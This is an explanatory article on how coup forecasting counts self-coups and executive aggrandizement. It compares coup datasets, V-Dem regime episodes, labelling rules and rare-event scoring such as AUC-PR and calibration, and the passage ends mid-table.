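# Self-coups and executive aggrandizement in coup forecasting

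## What self-coups and executive aggrandizement are, and how forecasts are judged

A self-coup, or *autogolpe* in Spanish, is a sudden and illegal move by a sitting leader against other parts of the state, such as the parliament or the courts, to keep or extend power. In executive aggrandizement, an elected leader reaches a similar end slowly by weakening the checks on the office one at a time, mostly by legal means. In both, the leader stays in office, whereas in an ordinary coup officers or officials try to remove the leader.

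Because of this difference, coup forecasts can omit self-coups. A forecasting model learns from data that mark each country-month or country-year with a one if the event happened and a zero if it did not. One widely used dataset, from *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011), includes only attempts to overthrow the chief executive. Powell and Thyne found 52 self-coups among the candidate events in 14 earlier studies and excluded them, which was reasonable because they wanted to separate coups from everything that resembles them. But a model trained on their data can estimate only the probability that someone will try to remove the president. A low score therefore doesn't show that the president is unlikely to shut the parliament.

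Some writers on AI safety expect heads of state to be among the people most likely to use AI to seize power. The online essay *The easiest pathway to control is through executive power* sets out this argument.

### Five terms

Powell and Thyne define a coup as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state to unseat the sitting chief executive. Plots and rumors do not count, but an attempt can count even if nobody dies. It succeeds if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. Powell and Thyne still used this definition when they updated their data in August 2026.

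Peru is the paradigmatic case of a self-coup, according to *A third wave of autocratization is here* (Lührmann and Lindberg, 2019). Alberto Fujimori won the presidency in 1990 without a majority in Congress. In April 1992, with the army's support, he closed Congress and suspended the constitution, and he stayed in office until 2000. Powell and Thyne's rule doesn't count this as a coup because Fujimori was already the chief executive, so a model trained under that rule learns from data that labels the closure of Congress a non-event.

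Scholars define self-coups differently. Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, uses "executive coup" only for cases in which a freely elected chief executive suspends the constitution outright to amass power in one sweep. Bermeo lists five in the 1990s (in Peru, Armenia, Belarus, Zambia and Haiti) but finds only one democracy, Niger, that had one between 2000 and 2013, which suggests that they are becoming rarer. The political scientists John Chin and Joe Wright use a broader definition in an Asia Times article written just after South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024. They include any illegal action a leader takes against others in the regime to stay in power longer or gain more of it, such as coercing officials into overturning a lost election.

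They find that only about one self-coup leader in five suspends or annuls the constitution, so a strict reading of Bermeo's wording would exclude most of their cases. They also find that self-coups are rising, with a third of all attempts by elected leaders since 1946 falling in the latest decade. The disagreement comes partly from timing, because Bermeo's count stops in 2013, and probably partly from the definition, which a forecaster has to choose before counting.

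Executive aggrandizement is Bermeo's term. It is slower than any kind of coup, and nobody replaces the executive. Its defining feature is that each change either goes to some sort of vote or is legally decreed by a freely elected official, so the leader can present it as the voters' will. Bermeo's first example is Turkey, where Recep Tayyip Erdoğan won a 2010 referendum on two dozen constitutional changes, and the president gained the power to name fourteen of the seventeen Constitutional Court judges. A 2014 law let the justice minister appoint members of the High Council of Judges. Within six months, more than three thousand sitting judges had lost their posts.

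Ecuador is a closer comparison with Peru. In a 2007 referendum, 82 percent of voters backed President Rafael Correa's proposal for a constitutional assembly. Correa then persuaded the new assembly to send Congress into permanent recess and take over lawmaking. Fujimori also removed the sitting legislature, but he relied on the army rather than a referendum.

Bermeo places these two types among six varieties of democratic backsliding, the state-led weakening or removal of institutions that sustain a democracy. By 2016, open-ended coups, executive coups (self-coups) and blatant fraud on election day were in decline. Executive aggrandizement was becoming more common, as was the strategic manipulation of elections long before polling day, for instance by keeping opponents off the ballot. The sixth variety is the "promissory" coup, whose leaders say they are defending democracy and promise early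 elections. Coup data cover only open-ended and promissory coups, in which somebody ousts the government, and exclude what sitting leaders do to stay in power.

*Incumbent takeovers* (Baturo and Tolstrup 2023) uses the term "incumbent takeover" for any expansion of power by a sitting leader, in dictatorships as well as democracies. Baturo and Tolstrup had noticed that scholars of democracy and scholars of autocracy were studying much the same behavior under different labels, so Viktor Orbán's Hungary and Xi Jinping's China were covered in separate literatures. A long takeover can also change a country's regime type, as Hugo Chávez's did in Venezuela.

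Autocratization is the broadest term. Lührmann and Lindberg define it as a substantial de facto decline in the core requirements of electoral democracy. It can start in a democracy or deepen an existing autocracy, and a president, a general or an invading army can cause it. Lührmann and Lindberg prefer the term to "backsliding", which suggests an involuntary return to an earlier condition, because the people responsible usually act deliberately and may produce a kind of regime the country has not had before.

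| Term | Who acts | Pace | Legality | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coup | Soldiers or officials, against the leader | Sudden | Illegal | Chile, 1973 |
| Self-coup | The sitting leader | Sudden | Illegal | Peru, 1992 |
| Executive aggrandizement | An elected leader | Gradual | Mostly legal | Turkey under Erdoğan |
| Incumbent takeover | The sitting leader, elected or not | Either | Either | China under Xi |
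| Autocratization | Anyone, foreign armies included | Either | Either | The Netherlands after the German invasion |

Pace and legality do not always correspond this neatly. Lührmann and Lindberg class Hitler's seizure of power in 1933 as a self-coup, although he used a statute, the Enabling Act. Chin and Wright use legality as their test, so they did not count the case of Bolivia's president Evo Morales, whom the legislature and the courts exempted from term limits in 2017, though they accept that such a step may harm democracy. The table has no name for slow and illegal conduct, such as a government's habit of ignoring court orders. Legality is also a less reliable criterion than pace, because a leader who has already picked the judges can often get a suitable ruling.

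### Scores and regime classes

A gradual power grab has no troop movements to date it by, so researchers rely on yearly scores. The main source is Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project at the University of Gothenburg. According to *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), more than 4,200 scholars and country experts take part, and the data cover over 600 attributes of democracy in 202 countries and territories, in some cases back to 1789. V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index (EDI) runs from 0 to 1. It follows the political scientist Robert Dahl's idea of "polyarchy": elected officials, free and fair elections, universal suffrage, and the freedoms of expression and association that make elections meaningful. Half of the index is a weighted average of its components and half is their product, so strength in one area only partly offsets weakness in another. A separate Liberal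 Component Index, not the EDI, covers checks on the executive by courts and parliament.

*Regimes of the World (RoW)* (Lührmann, Tannenberg and Lindberg 2018) uses the scores to sort countries into four classes. A country is a democracy if its elections are multiparty in practice and free and fair, with a score above 2 on a 0-to-4 scale for each, and its EDI exceeds 0.5. A democracy is liberal if it also passes high thresholds for access to justice, transparent law enforcement and the Liberal Component Index (above 0.8), and electoral otherwise. Countries that are not democracies are electoral autocracies if they hold multiparty elections for the chief executive and the legislature, and closed autocracies if they do not.

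Nord and colleagues counted 31 liberal democracies, 56 electoral democracies, 57 electoral autocracies and 35 closed autocracies at the end of 2025. Twenty-one countries were so close to the line between democracy and autocracy that measurement error could have put them on the wrong side, so anyone forecasting which countries will cross that line is partly forecasting measurement error.

Lührmann and Lindberg also use the EDI to measure the pace of autocratization, taking the largest one-year fall within a spell as a percentage of the whole scale. The largest fall was 26 percent in Germany's spell from 1930 to 1935, 7 percent in Turkey's from 2008 to 2017, and 5 percent in Russia's from 1993. For spells that began in democracies, the median was 31 percent in the two earlier waves and 8 percent in the wave they date from 1994.

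### Judging a forecast of a rare event

Few countries have a self-coup in any one year, so a poor forecast can look accurate. If 4 out of 100 countries had one in a given year, the base rate, which is how often the event happens before considering any predictors, would be 4 percent. A forecaster who answered "no" for every country would be right 96 percent of the time but would miss all four self-coups.

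Suppose a model ranks the countries by risk and flags the top ten, which include three of the four countries that had events. The model makes eight mistakes, seven false alarms and one miss, so its accuracy is 92 percent. This is lower than the other forecast's accuracy, but a diplomat would still prefer the model. Its precision, the share of flagged countries that had the event, is 3 in 10, more than seven times the base rate. Its recall, the share of events that occurred in flagged countries, is 3 in 4.

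Precision and recall both depend on how many countries are flagged, here ten. Two common scores avoid that choice by using the whole ranking. AUC-ROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random country with the event ranks above a random country without it. Random ranking scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1. The invented year has 4 countries with the event and 96 without, which makes 384 pairs. Suppose the four event countries ranked 2nd, 5th, 9th and 30th. They would have 1, 3, 6 and 26 event-free countries above them, so the model would order 36 pairs wrongly and 348 correctly, for an AUC-ROC of 348/384, or 0.91.

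AUC-PR, the area under the precision-recall curve, reflects how many false alarms come with each event caught. A common way to estimate it is to go down the ranked list and average the precision at each event: (1/2 + 2/5 + 3/9 + 4/30) / 4, or 0.34. With many cases, a random ranking scores about the base rate, here 0.04, so 0.34 is well above chance, although it looks much less impressive than 0.91.

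AUC-PR is more informative than AUC-ROC for rare events because adding countries that are obviously safe doesn't raise it. If we add another 100 countries that nobody thinks are at risk, all event-free and ranked at the bottom of the list, AUC-ROC rises to 0.95 because the model now orders 748 of 784 pairs correctly. AUC-PR stays at 0.34, since the model is no better at finding the countries in danger. However, the AUC-PR expected by chance changes with the base rate, so a score of 0.34 reflects a different level of skill for a rare event than for a common one.

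Both AUC scores depend only on the order in which a model ranks cases. Calibration concerns the probabilities themselves. When a model assigns 30 percent to a set of cases, the event should happen in about 30 percent of them. If the model assigns about 30 percent to each of the ten flagged countries and about 1 percent to each of the other ninety, the expected total is 3.9 events, and the invented year had 4. If it assigns 90 percent and 3 percent in the same order, both AUC scores stay the same, but the expected total rises to nearly 12. One year is too little data to show whether either set of probabilities is well calibrated, because three events in ten cases are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

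These scores mean little when they are calculated on the same years used to fit the model. Researchers therefore fit a model on training years, say 1970 to 2005, and score it on later test years. Randomly splitting country-years between the two sets is a poor substitute, because Venezuela in 2004 looks much like Venezuela in 2003, so training on one makes the other easier to predict.

Even a clean split between training and test data by date causes problems here, because the events being forecast have changed. Lührmann and Lindberg classify autocratization in democracies before 1994 as coups and similar illegal seizures of power (39 percent), self-coups (32 percent) and foreign invasions (29 percent). Since then, 70 percent of it has been gradual erosion under leaders who took office legally, a type they could not discern in the earlier period. A model trained only on the earlier years would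 therefore have no training examples of the most common type in the test data.

A test forecast, made afterwards for years held back from training, is also easier than a live forecast published before the event. Nord and colleagues explain that V-Dem recalculates its entire dataset every year, including past years. A test forecast for 2015 made today can therefore use 2014 scores that were not available in 2014.

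## How coup datasets count seizures by sitting leaders

While V-Dem's yearly scores can show that a country became less democratic, an event dataset can show who did what and on which day. Its compilers must first decide who can commit a coup and against whom, which determines whether the dataset includes a president who closes parliament.

Powell and Thyne count "only attempts to overthrow the chief executive". They left out a 1962 case in Syria because the leader himself seized power. Khaled el-Azm became premier legally, through a vote of confidence in the Syrian Assembly, then dissolved parliament and began to rule by decree. The rule also excludes attacks on other institutions by people who are not the leader. In December 1964, military leaders in South Vietnam dissolved the High National Council and the provisional legislature and arrested politicians, but the rule excludes this case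 because they made no move against the president.

Some earlier compilers used broader definitions. The 14 earlier lists that Powell and Thyne merged held 2,141 possible coups between 1950 and 2006. One of those lists included the executive "him/herself" among the possible perpetrators, and another had a definition broad enough to include self-coups. Definitions that exclude self-coups are still common in recent work. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2023), which introduces a dataset on the people who led 474 coups from 1950 to 2020, states, "All coups seek to topple the political leadership."

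Powell and Thyne exclude plots and rumors, which governments sometimes invent to justify emergency rule. This makes sense for a study of coups, but it is a drawback for forecasting self-coups, because a president who announces a fictitious plot and then assumes emergency powers may be starting one. The data may soon change in other ways, since Powell announced in August 2026 that larger updates in the following weeks would bring "substantial revisions".

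### Two coup lists with a place for incumbents

The Center for Systemic Peace, which also produces the Polity scores of regime type, records self-coups separately from coups. Marshall and Marshall (2019), in *Coup d’État Events, 1946-2018*, define a coup as a forceful seizure of executive power by "a dissident/opposition faction within the country's ruling or political elites". This definition excludes sitting presidents, who do not belong to a dissident faction. Their yearly file has an "auto-coup" indicator, grouped with foreign invasions and assassinations as events "not considered coup events". The indicator marks years in which a ruling executive, usually an elected one, subverted the constitutional order, and it requires "the imposition of an autocratic regime".

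Their case list has 39 entries for 1946 to 2018, including Peru in 1992, Niger in 2009, Turkey in both 2014 and 2016, and Venezuela in 2017. The entry for Algeria in January 1992 names the High Committee of State, which took over after the president resigned, so it is unclear which sitting leader seized power. Some dates also look wrong. The entry for Ferdinand Marcos in the Philippines is dated November 1969, but he declared martial law in September 1972. The entry for Juan María Bordaberry in Uruguay is dated November 1971, but he closed parliament in June 1973. A model trained to find warning signs in the year before each event would use data from the wrong year in both cases. The Center for Systemic Peace has since extended the coup data to 2021.

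The Cline Center, at the University of Illinois, counts self-coups as coups. Its definition, set out in the Cline Center's *It Was an Attempted Auto-Coup* (2022), covers efforts to remove the national executive and also efforts to displace "the authority of the highest levels of one or more branches of government". A parliament or a supreme court can therefore be the target. An event must meet five criteria:

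- somebody initiated it;
- the target has real control over national policy;
- there is a credible threat to the target's hold on power;
- the means are illegal or irregular;
- the effort is organized.

Whether the perpetrators are inside or outside the government affects only the type of coup. A coup is an auto-coup when the chief executive "uses illegal or extra-legal means to assume extraordinary powers", takes over the powers of other branches or makes them powerless.

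The current release, version 2.2.2 of February 2026, has 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* page divides them into 472 realized coups, 408 attempts and 281 conspiracies, meaning plans that were thwarted before the plotters acted. These totals mix attacks on leaders with attacks by leaders, so a forecaster studying either kind has to filter by type first. The totals also depend heavily on the rules for including events. For the January 2025 release, Cline Center researchers reviewed the events that Powell and Thyne had discarded and added 66 of them.

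### The classification of January 6, 2021

On January 6, 2021, a crowd stormed the US Capitol while Congress was certifying Donald Trump's defeat in the presidential election. The Cline Center revised its classification of the attack over almost two years.

The Cline Center issued a provisional statement two days after the January 6, 2021 attack on the U.S. Capitol. The attackers had clearly threatened the authority of Congress, but the center did not yet know whether anyone had organized the assault in advance, or whether the attackers wanted to change who controlled the government or only to disrupt its work. By January 27, its researchers had reviewed court documents, videos and participants' own statements. They concluded that at least one group in the crowd had planned and equipped itself for violence, and that at least one meant to usurp Congress's power to certify the election and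 so keep Trump in office after January 20. They therefore classified the attack as an attempted coup.

The researchers classed the Capitol attack as a "dissident" coup, one started by a small group of discontented former officials, religious leaders, business owners or ordinary civilians. Their January statement left the president's role open, adding that clear evidence of executive branch involvement would also make it an attempted auto-coup, PolitiFact reported. A year after the attack, the label was still "attempted dissident coup", according to *Political scientist looks back on event at the U.S. Capitol one year later* (Ciciora, 2022), an interview with the center's director, Scott Althaus.

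The Cline Center added the auto-coup label on December 15, 2022, after witnesses had testified under oath to a House committee. It kept the dissident label because people in the same event had done different things. Althaus told the Illinois News Bureau that no single piece of evidence had tipped the decision. In January 2021 the researchers had known only that Trump encouraged the crowd. Later evidence connected him to the effort to displace Congress. The data file released that day mistakenly left out the dissident label, and the center restored it a week later.

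John Chin and Joe Wright also list Trump among leaders who attempted a self-coup, but in their Asia Times article they point to different conduct: his pressure on local officials and Vice President Mike Pence to overturn the election result. By that standard, Trump would have attempted a self-coup even if nobody had entered the Capitol. Powell and Thyne's rule excludes both versions.

The delay complicates forecasting. If forecasters had been asked in late 2020 whether the United States would have an attempted self-coup by the end of January 2021, the correct answer under the Cline Center's classification would have been "no" for almost two years and then "yes". The change also depended on an investigation with the power to call witnesses, and few countries hold such an investigation into a recent president's conduct. Without one, an attack by a leader's supporters is likely to stay in the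 data as the work of dissidents.

### Datasets built for power grabs

Researchers studying seizures by sitting leaders have had to assemble their own lists. In *Power Grabs from the Top*, Goldsmith (2024) combined eight existing datasets with original research and found that scholars did not agree even on where and when self-coups had happened. Goldsmith accepted 147 events between 1950 and 2022 and listed separately 90 candidates that did not fully meet the criteria. A qualifying event had to be sudden and illegal, and the incumbent had to be a "direct" participant, which excludes power grabs by the leader's allies alone.

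Adding the 90 near misses would raise the total by 61 percent, so a forecaster can fit a model with and without them to see how far the results depend on the definition. Goldsmith also records each event's perpetrators, targets and methods, along with a "flashpoint" date, which a monthly forecast needs. An illustrative analysis of the data suggests that foreign economic aid tends to lower the chance of competitive elections after a self-coup, but not after an ordinary coup. If that result is confirmed, it is a reason to model the two separately.

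Chin and Wright, with David Carter, built the Colpus dataset of coup types, which covers the period since the Second World War. They write in Asia Times that the perpetrators of an ordinary coup try to take power from "an incumbent or presumptive leader". The word "presumptive" covers cases where soldiers stop an election winner from taking office. If the outgoing president blocks the winner, the event goes in their separate self-coup dataset, which they compiled over three years with students at Carnegie Mellon University. An event counts as a self-coup only if the leader's illegal action is concrete and observable.

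There are 46 recorded self-coups by democratically elected leaders since 1945, including South Korea's in December 2024. Over half of these attempts targeted the courts or the legislature. Around 40 percent sought to undermine an election or keep its winner out of office, and the rest targeted other members of the regime or a figurehead executive. Only a quarter involved a declaration of emergency. Attacks on opposition parties and interference in elections were much more common, so someone who watches only for a decree of martial law will miss most cases.

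Baturo and Tolstrup's dataset is much broader and includes slow takeovers as well as sudden ones. They used 11 datasets and their own research to compile 495 takeover events by 279 leaders in 132 countries between 1918 and 2019. They estimate when each takeover began, how long the leader had been in office by then and how long the takeover lasted. The average leader in the data has 1.8 events, so a random split can put the same leader in both the training and the test data.

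| Dataset | What it counts | Years | Events | Events per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall and Marshall | Auto-coups that brought in an autocratic regime | 1946–2018 | 39 | 0.5 |
| Chin and Wright in Asia Times | Self-coups by elected leaders | 1945–2024 | 46 | 0.6 |
| Goldsmith | Self-coups by any leader | 1950–2022 | 147 | 2.0 |
| Baturo and Tolstrup | Takeovers of any speed by any leader | 1918–2019 | 495 | 4.9 |

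The highest rate among the datasets is about nine times the lowest. Some of the difference comes from the years and countries each dataset covers, but most of it probably comes from the definitions. This difference changes the base rate, and therefore what a given AUC-PR score means. The base rate also depends on the period. Chin and Wright found a recent rise, with about 15 of their 46 self-coups in the latest decade, or 1.5 a year. A forecaster who used the long-run average of 0.6 a year would expect fewer than half as many.

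Some researchers use these terms differently. Zhu (2024), in *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, uses "autocoup" for leaders who stay in office beyond their mandated term. A president who shut the legislature mid-term and left office on schedule would have committed a self-coup in Goldsmith's sense but not an autocoup in Zhu's.

In *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018) present the Historical Regimes Data, which divide the history of 197 countries and territories from 1789 to 2016 into more than 1,900 regimes. They define a regime as the formal and informal rules that are essential for choosing leaders and keeping them in power. When those rules change substantially, the regime ends, and the coders record the date and one of 14 modes of breakdown. These include coups, popular uprisings, self-coups and other incumbent-guided transformations.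 Coups and incumbent-guided transformations are the two most common modes over the whole period.

The dataset by Djuve and colleagues gives a forecaster many more cases and a history that begins long before 1945. It also has a fairly low threshold for a new regime. For the countries and years it shares with an older dataset by Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz, it has 925 regimes, while the older dataset has 280 autocratic regimes and 207 democratic episodes. For example, Geddes and her co-authors treat Iran as one regime from 1925 until the Shah fled in 1979, but Djuve and colleagues end one regime with the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and another with the coup of 1953.

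Two features of these data complicate forecasts of power grabs. First, an incumbent can guide a regime toward democracy as well as away from it, so the analyst has to check what kind of regime came next. Second, Djuve and colleagues do not treat minor constitutional amendments or changes to the electoral formula as the end of a regime, so a leader who dismantles checks through a long series of minor changes enters the data only when one of them is large enough to count as the end of a regime.

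### Five events under five rules

The next table shows how the rules apply to particular events. "Listed" and "left out" mean that the compilers themselves included or excluded the case. "Fits" and "does not fit" are interpretations based on the compilers' written definitions.

| Event | Powell and Thyne | Cline Center | Marshall and Marshall, to 2018 | Chin and Wright in Asia Times | Baturo and Tolstrup, to 2019 |
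|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peru, 1992: Fujimori closes Congress | Does not fit | Fits | Listed, but not as a coup | Fits | Fits |
| Guatemala, 1993: President Serrano dissolves Congress and falls within days | Does not fit | Fits, as an attempt | Left out | Fits | Doubtful, since it failed |
| Bolivia, 2017: the courts free Morales from term limits | Does not fit | Does not fit | Left out | Left out | Fits |
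| United States, 2020–21: Trump tries to overturn the election | Does not fit | Listed, as an attempt | Too late | Listed | Too late |
| South Korea, 2024: Yoon declares martial law | Does not fit | Fits, as an attempt | Too late | Listed | Too late |

None of the five cases fits Powell and Thyne's definition. Marshall and Marshall list Fujimori because he succeeded, but not Jorge Serrano, who tried much the same thing about a year later and failed. The datasets differ on Bolivia because they treat legality differently. Baturo and Tolstrup count evading term limits as a form of takeover, while Chin and Wright exclude changes that followed constitutional procedure.

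Merging these datasets would lengthen the list without improving it, since they use different rules and can code the same event differently without either being in error. It makes more sense to choose the dataset whose rule matches the question. Goldsmith's fits questions about sudden and illegal moves by any leader, and Chin and Wright's fits those about elected leaders alone. Only Baturo and Tolstrup's comes close to fitting questions about slow takeovers, and their data end in 2019.

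### Why so many recorded self-coups succeed

Chin and Wright report in Asia Times that more than four in five self-coup attempts by elected leaders succeed, compared with only about half of traditional coup attempts. There is good reason to expect a gap, because a sitting president already commands the army and the police and does not have to capture a palace. Leaders also choose when to act, and presumably hold back when the odds look bad. But at least part of the gap would also appear if failed and abandoned self-coups were harder to find than failed traditional coups.

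The two success rates measure slightly different things. Powell and Thyne's seven-day test makes no sense for a leader who already held power. Chin and Wright count Joaquín Balaguer of the Dominican Republic as a failure, although he stayed in office for two years after the flawed 1994 election, because he had to accept a new election in which he could not run. The self-coup rate also covers only elected leaders, while the ordinary coup rate includes attempts against dictators.

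Some lists exclude failed self-coups because of their coding rules. Marshall and Marshall's auto-coup indicator counts only cases that end in an autocratic regime, so its success rate is 100 percent by definition. Failed attempts can appear elsewhere in their files, recorded as the leader's fall from power. In May 1951 President Arnulfo Arias of Panama announced that he would suspend the constitution and bring back a more authoritarian one. The National Assembly voted to impeach him, and he surrendered two days after his announcement, following a gun battle at the palace. In October 2000 General Robert Guéï of Ivory Coast threatened to nullify an election he had lost, then fled the country when crowds came out against him. *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2015* (Marshall and Marshall 2016) lists both men among leaders who had to resign over poor performance or loss of authority, so a list of self-coups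 based only on the auto-coup indicator would omit them.

Chin and Wright include failed attempts, such as Pedro Castillo's in Peru in 2022, so their figure deserves more weight. They count more than four-fifths of 46 attempts as successful, which means at least 37 successes and at most 9 failures. Chance alone is unlikely to explain why this rate is so far above one-half, since 37 successes out of 46 is compatible with a true rate of roughly 67 to 89 percent. Unrecorded failures could explain it, but there would have to be at least 28 of them, about three times the number recorded.

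Whether 28 is plausible depends on how easily a self-coup can fail unseen. A president who sends troops to parliament and loses will probably face impeachment or a trial, so that failure is hard to hide. Attempts that fail in private leave much less evidence. Chin and Wright find that most self-coups fail when military and party elites desert the leader. If the defense minister refuses before any order goes out, Chin and Wright have no observable action to record.

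Compilers seem to find successful coups early and failures later. In December 2022 the Cline Center's dataset had 441 realized coups, 346 attempts and 188 conspiracies. By February 2026 it had gained 31 realized coups, 62 attempts and 93 conspiracies, so five-sixths of the growth came from events that did not succeed. Some of the 186 additions were new events, but at least 113 came from searching other researchers' lists. Marshall and Marshall say they are confident that their own list of successful coups is complete, but less confident about attempts and plots.

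Those counts also allow a rough correction for abandoned self-coups. In the current Cline data, 54 percent of realized and attempted coups succeeded, but the rate falls to 41 percent when conspiracies are included. There are 281 conspiracies and 880 public events, a ratio of about one to three. If abandoned self-coups were as common relative to public ones, there would be about 15 of them in addition to Chin and Wright's 46, and the self-coup success rate would drop from about 80 percent to 61 percent, still well above 41 percent. For it to fall to 41 percent, there would have to be about 45 abandoned self-coups, roughly as many as were recorded.

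Governments publicize plots against themselves and sometimes make them up, as Powell and Thyne warn, but they have every reason to hide their own. A leader's own plot is also harder to detect, because a meeting between a president and a general is ordinary business, while a secret meeting of colonels is suspicious. The true proportion of abandoned self-coups is therefore probably higher than one to three, though nobody has measured it. Sitting leaders probably do succeed more often than outsiders, but four in five is best read as the success rate for self-coups that reached a public act.

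It can be hard to tell whether a plot got far enough to count as an attempted coup. In February 2024 the Cline Center reclassified an event in Brazil in December 2022, the last month of Jair Bolsonaro's presidency, from an attempted coup to a conspiracy. A researcher who calculates success rates from realized and attempted coups would have counted the event as a failure before the change and would exclude it afterwards.

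## Using V-Dem's regime episodes as a forecast target

Baturo and Tolstrup's list stops in 2019. For slow takeovers after that, a forecaster can use V-Dem's scores, which run to the end of 2025 and are extended by a year every spring. But a forecast needs a yes-or-no outcome, so someone has to decide how large a fall in the score counts and where one decline ends and the next begins.

The Episodes of Regime Transformation (ERT) dataset settles both questions with fixed rules. Maerz, Edgell and colleagues built it because the usual measures lose information, as they explain in *Episodes of regime transformation*. Counting only the years when a democracy becomes an autocracy misses every decline that stopped before that point. Using yearly changes in the democracy score treats a change of 0.05 as equally important in Saudi Arabia, which scored 0.02 in 2019, and in Denmark, which scored 0.90.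 ERT defines an episode as a sustained rise or fall in the score, whether or not the country ends up in a different regime class.

### The rules, with a worked example

An autocratization episode can start in any year when a country's Electoral Democracy Index (EDI) falls by at least 0.01, but it enters the data only if the total fall reaches 0.10. If a hypothetical democracy scores 0.80 in 2010 and then declines for four years, the decline counts as an episode only if the score falls to 0.70 or lower.

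| Year | EDI | Change from previous year | Total fall since 2010 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 0.80 | – | – | Last year before the decline |
| 2011 | 0.79 | −0.01 | 0.01 | Possible start |
| 2012 | 0.77 | −0.02 | 0.03 | Total too small |
| 2013 | 0.74 | −0.03 | 0.06 | Total too small |
| 2014 | 0.69 | −0.05 | 0.11 | Episode confirmed, with onset in 2011 |

The fall in 2011 is just large enough to open a possible episode. The total fall passes 0.10 in 2014, so the 2011 onset enters the data three years afterward. The code in V-Dem Institute's *R/get_eps.R* measures the total fall from the last score before the decline, which can decide a borderline case. If the country had scored 0.70 in 2014, its fall from 0.80 would just qualify, but a fall measured from 0.79 would not.

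Three conditions can end an episode:

- Five years pass without another yearly fall of at least 0.01. In the example, the country scores 0.69 every year from 2015 to 2019.
- The score rises by 0.03 or more in a single year, for instance to 0.73 in 2015.
- Smaller rises add up to 0.10 within five years, for instance 0.02 a year until the score reaches 0.79 in 2019.

In all three versions the episode's end year is 2014, the last year with a fall of at least 0.01. In *Episodes of Regime Transformation Dataset (v2.0) Codebook*, Edgell, Maerz and colleagues (2020) say they chose five years because most countries hold elections about that often. They found no episode in the data available then that ended through small rises alone. A brief pause doesn't end an episode. If the score went from 0.69 to 0.70 and then to 0.67, the decline would continue through 2016.

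The same conditions can end a possible episode before the decline is large enough to count. If the score had recovered from 0.74 to 0.78 in 2014, the possible episode would have closed with a total fall of only 0.06, and the data would show no episode. Nord and colleagues treat such movements as fluctuations that could result from uncertainty in the underlying measures.

### Outcomes and counts

An episode that starts in a democracy can end in four ways. It is a democratic breakdown if the country drops below the line for democracy in the Regimes of the World (RoW) classes and then becomes a closed autocracy, holds an election that is not free and fair, or stays autocratic for five years. If the country climbs back above the line before any of that happens, the outcome is a "preempted" breakdown. If it never crosses the line, the outcome is "diminished democracy" when its score settles at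 the lower level and "averted regression" when the score rebounds. The rebound can be partial. In the example, a rise to 0.73 in 2015 would count as averted regression even though the country would have regained only 0.04 of the 0.11 it lost.

For 1900 to 2019, Maerz and colleagues counted 253 autocratization episodes, of which 96 began in democracies. Of the 84 with known outcomes, 65 (77 percent) ended in breakdown. Democracy survived in the other 19, of which 14 were classed as averted regression, five as preempted breakdown, and none as diminished democracy. Other measures of regime change often do not match these breakdowns. The Polity index, with a common cutoff for democracy, shows a breakdown during only 30 of the 65 episodes.

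The latest release of the V-Dem Institute's *Episodes of Regime Transformation (ERT)*, version 16, uses data up to 2025. Nord and colleagues count 44 countries in ongoing autocratization episodes at the end of that year, down from a record 50 in 2021. Twenty-eight of the 44 were democracies when the decline began, and 15 of those (54 percent) have already broken down. That share is not comparable to the historical 77 percent because the current episodes are unfinished. Eight of the 13 surviving democracies were added to the list only in the last two years.

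The historical totals also change from one release to the next. *Democracy in Trouble*, by Williamson, Akor and Edgell, used version 13, which runs to 2022, and found 92 episodes in democracies, four fewer than Maerz and colleagues had found in a shorter period. Both counts include 65 breakdowns, but the newer one has ten survivors instead of 19. Forecasters therefore need to state which release they used if others are to check their results. Those who don't want to run the code can download yearly classes for 1900 to 2025, including one for "eroding democracies", from Our World in Data's *About this data* (2026). Its description still gives the total from the release that ended in 2019, which was 680 episodes in both directions.

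### A label for seizures led by the executive

Episodes say nothing about who caused the decline, so a forecaster interested in sitting leaders has to build that into the label. The following procedure produces one row for each country and year:

1. Keep the years in which the country is a democracy.
2. Drop the years in which it is already in an autocratization episode, since a new one cannot start then.
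3. Mark each remaining year with a one if an episode starts in either of the next two years, and with a zero otherwise.
4. Change the ones to zeros if a military coup, a war or a foreign intervention drove the episode.

In the invented country, 2009 and 2010 get a one, and 2011 to 2014 drop out. In V-Dem's data for 2025, the first two steps leave 74 countries, which are the 87 democracies minus the 13 already declining. Each episode usually produces two positive rows, which should go together into either the training data or the test data. The most recent years are provisional because some declines now under way have not yet reached 0.10.

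The fourth step matters most for data from before 1994, when coups and foreign invasions caused most autocratization in democracies. A model trained on all the data from that period would mostly learn what precedes coups and invasions.

For episodes that were military coups, changing the ones to zeros is better than deleting the rows. Argentina's 1966 episode is an example. Nobody forecasting in 1965 could have known that soldiers would cause the coming decline, so a test that leaves out 1965 for that reason uses information from the future. With a zero in that row, the model has to separate the risk of a coup from the risk of a takeover by the president, as it would in a live forecast.

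Relabeling every episode that contains a coup would be a mistake. Maerz and colleagues found that coups usually come late in a democracy's decline and rarely at its start. More than a third of the episodes that ended in breakdown included at least one coup. Thailand's episode ran from 2005 to 2006, and soldiers seized power in its final year, so the coup cannot explain why the decline began. About 30 percent of breakdown episodes involved armed conflict inside the country, which also may not have started the decline. The label should depend on whether a coup, a war or an invasion set off the decline.

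Some declines have none of these causes, but the executive did not drive them either. Moldova's score fell between 2013 and 2017 while wealthy politicians captured the state and banks lost more than a billion dollars to fraud, but Williamson and colleagues found no sitting leader trying to dismantle institutions. Peru has been in an episode since 2021. Nord and colleagues say it is not executive aggrandizement, and the country has had seven presidents in that time, only one of them directly elected. Labeling an episode as executive aggrandizement therefore requires positive evidence that the leader drove the decline, which usually means reading case histories.

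The leader in office in an episode's onset year may not be responsible for most of the decline. In the current US episode, the first decline was in 2024, but Nord and colleagues attribute most of the damage to Donald Trump's second presidency, which began in January 2025.

### How many episodes remain

Researchers have drawn this boundary in different ways, and the number of cases depends heavily on where they put it.

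| Study | Period | Episodes included | Number |
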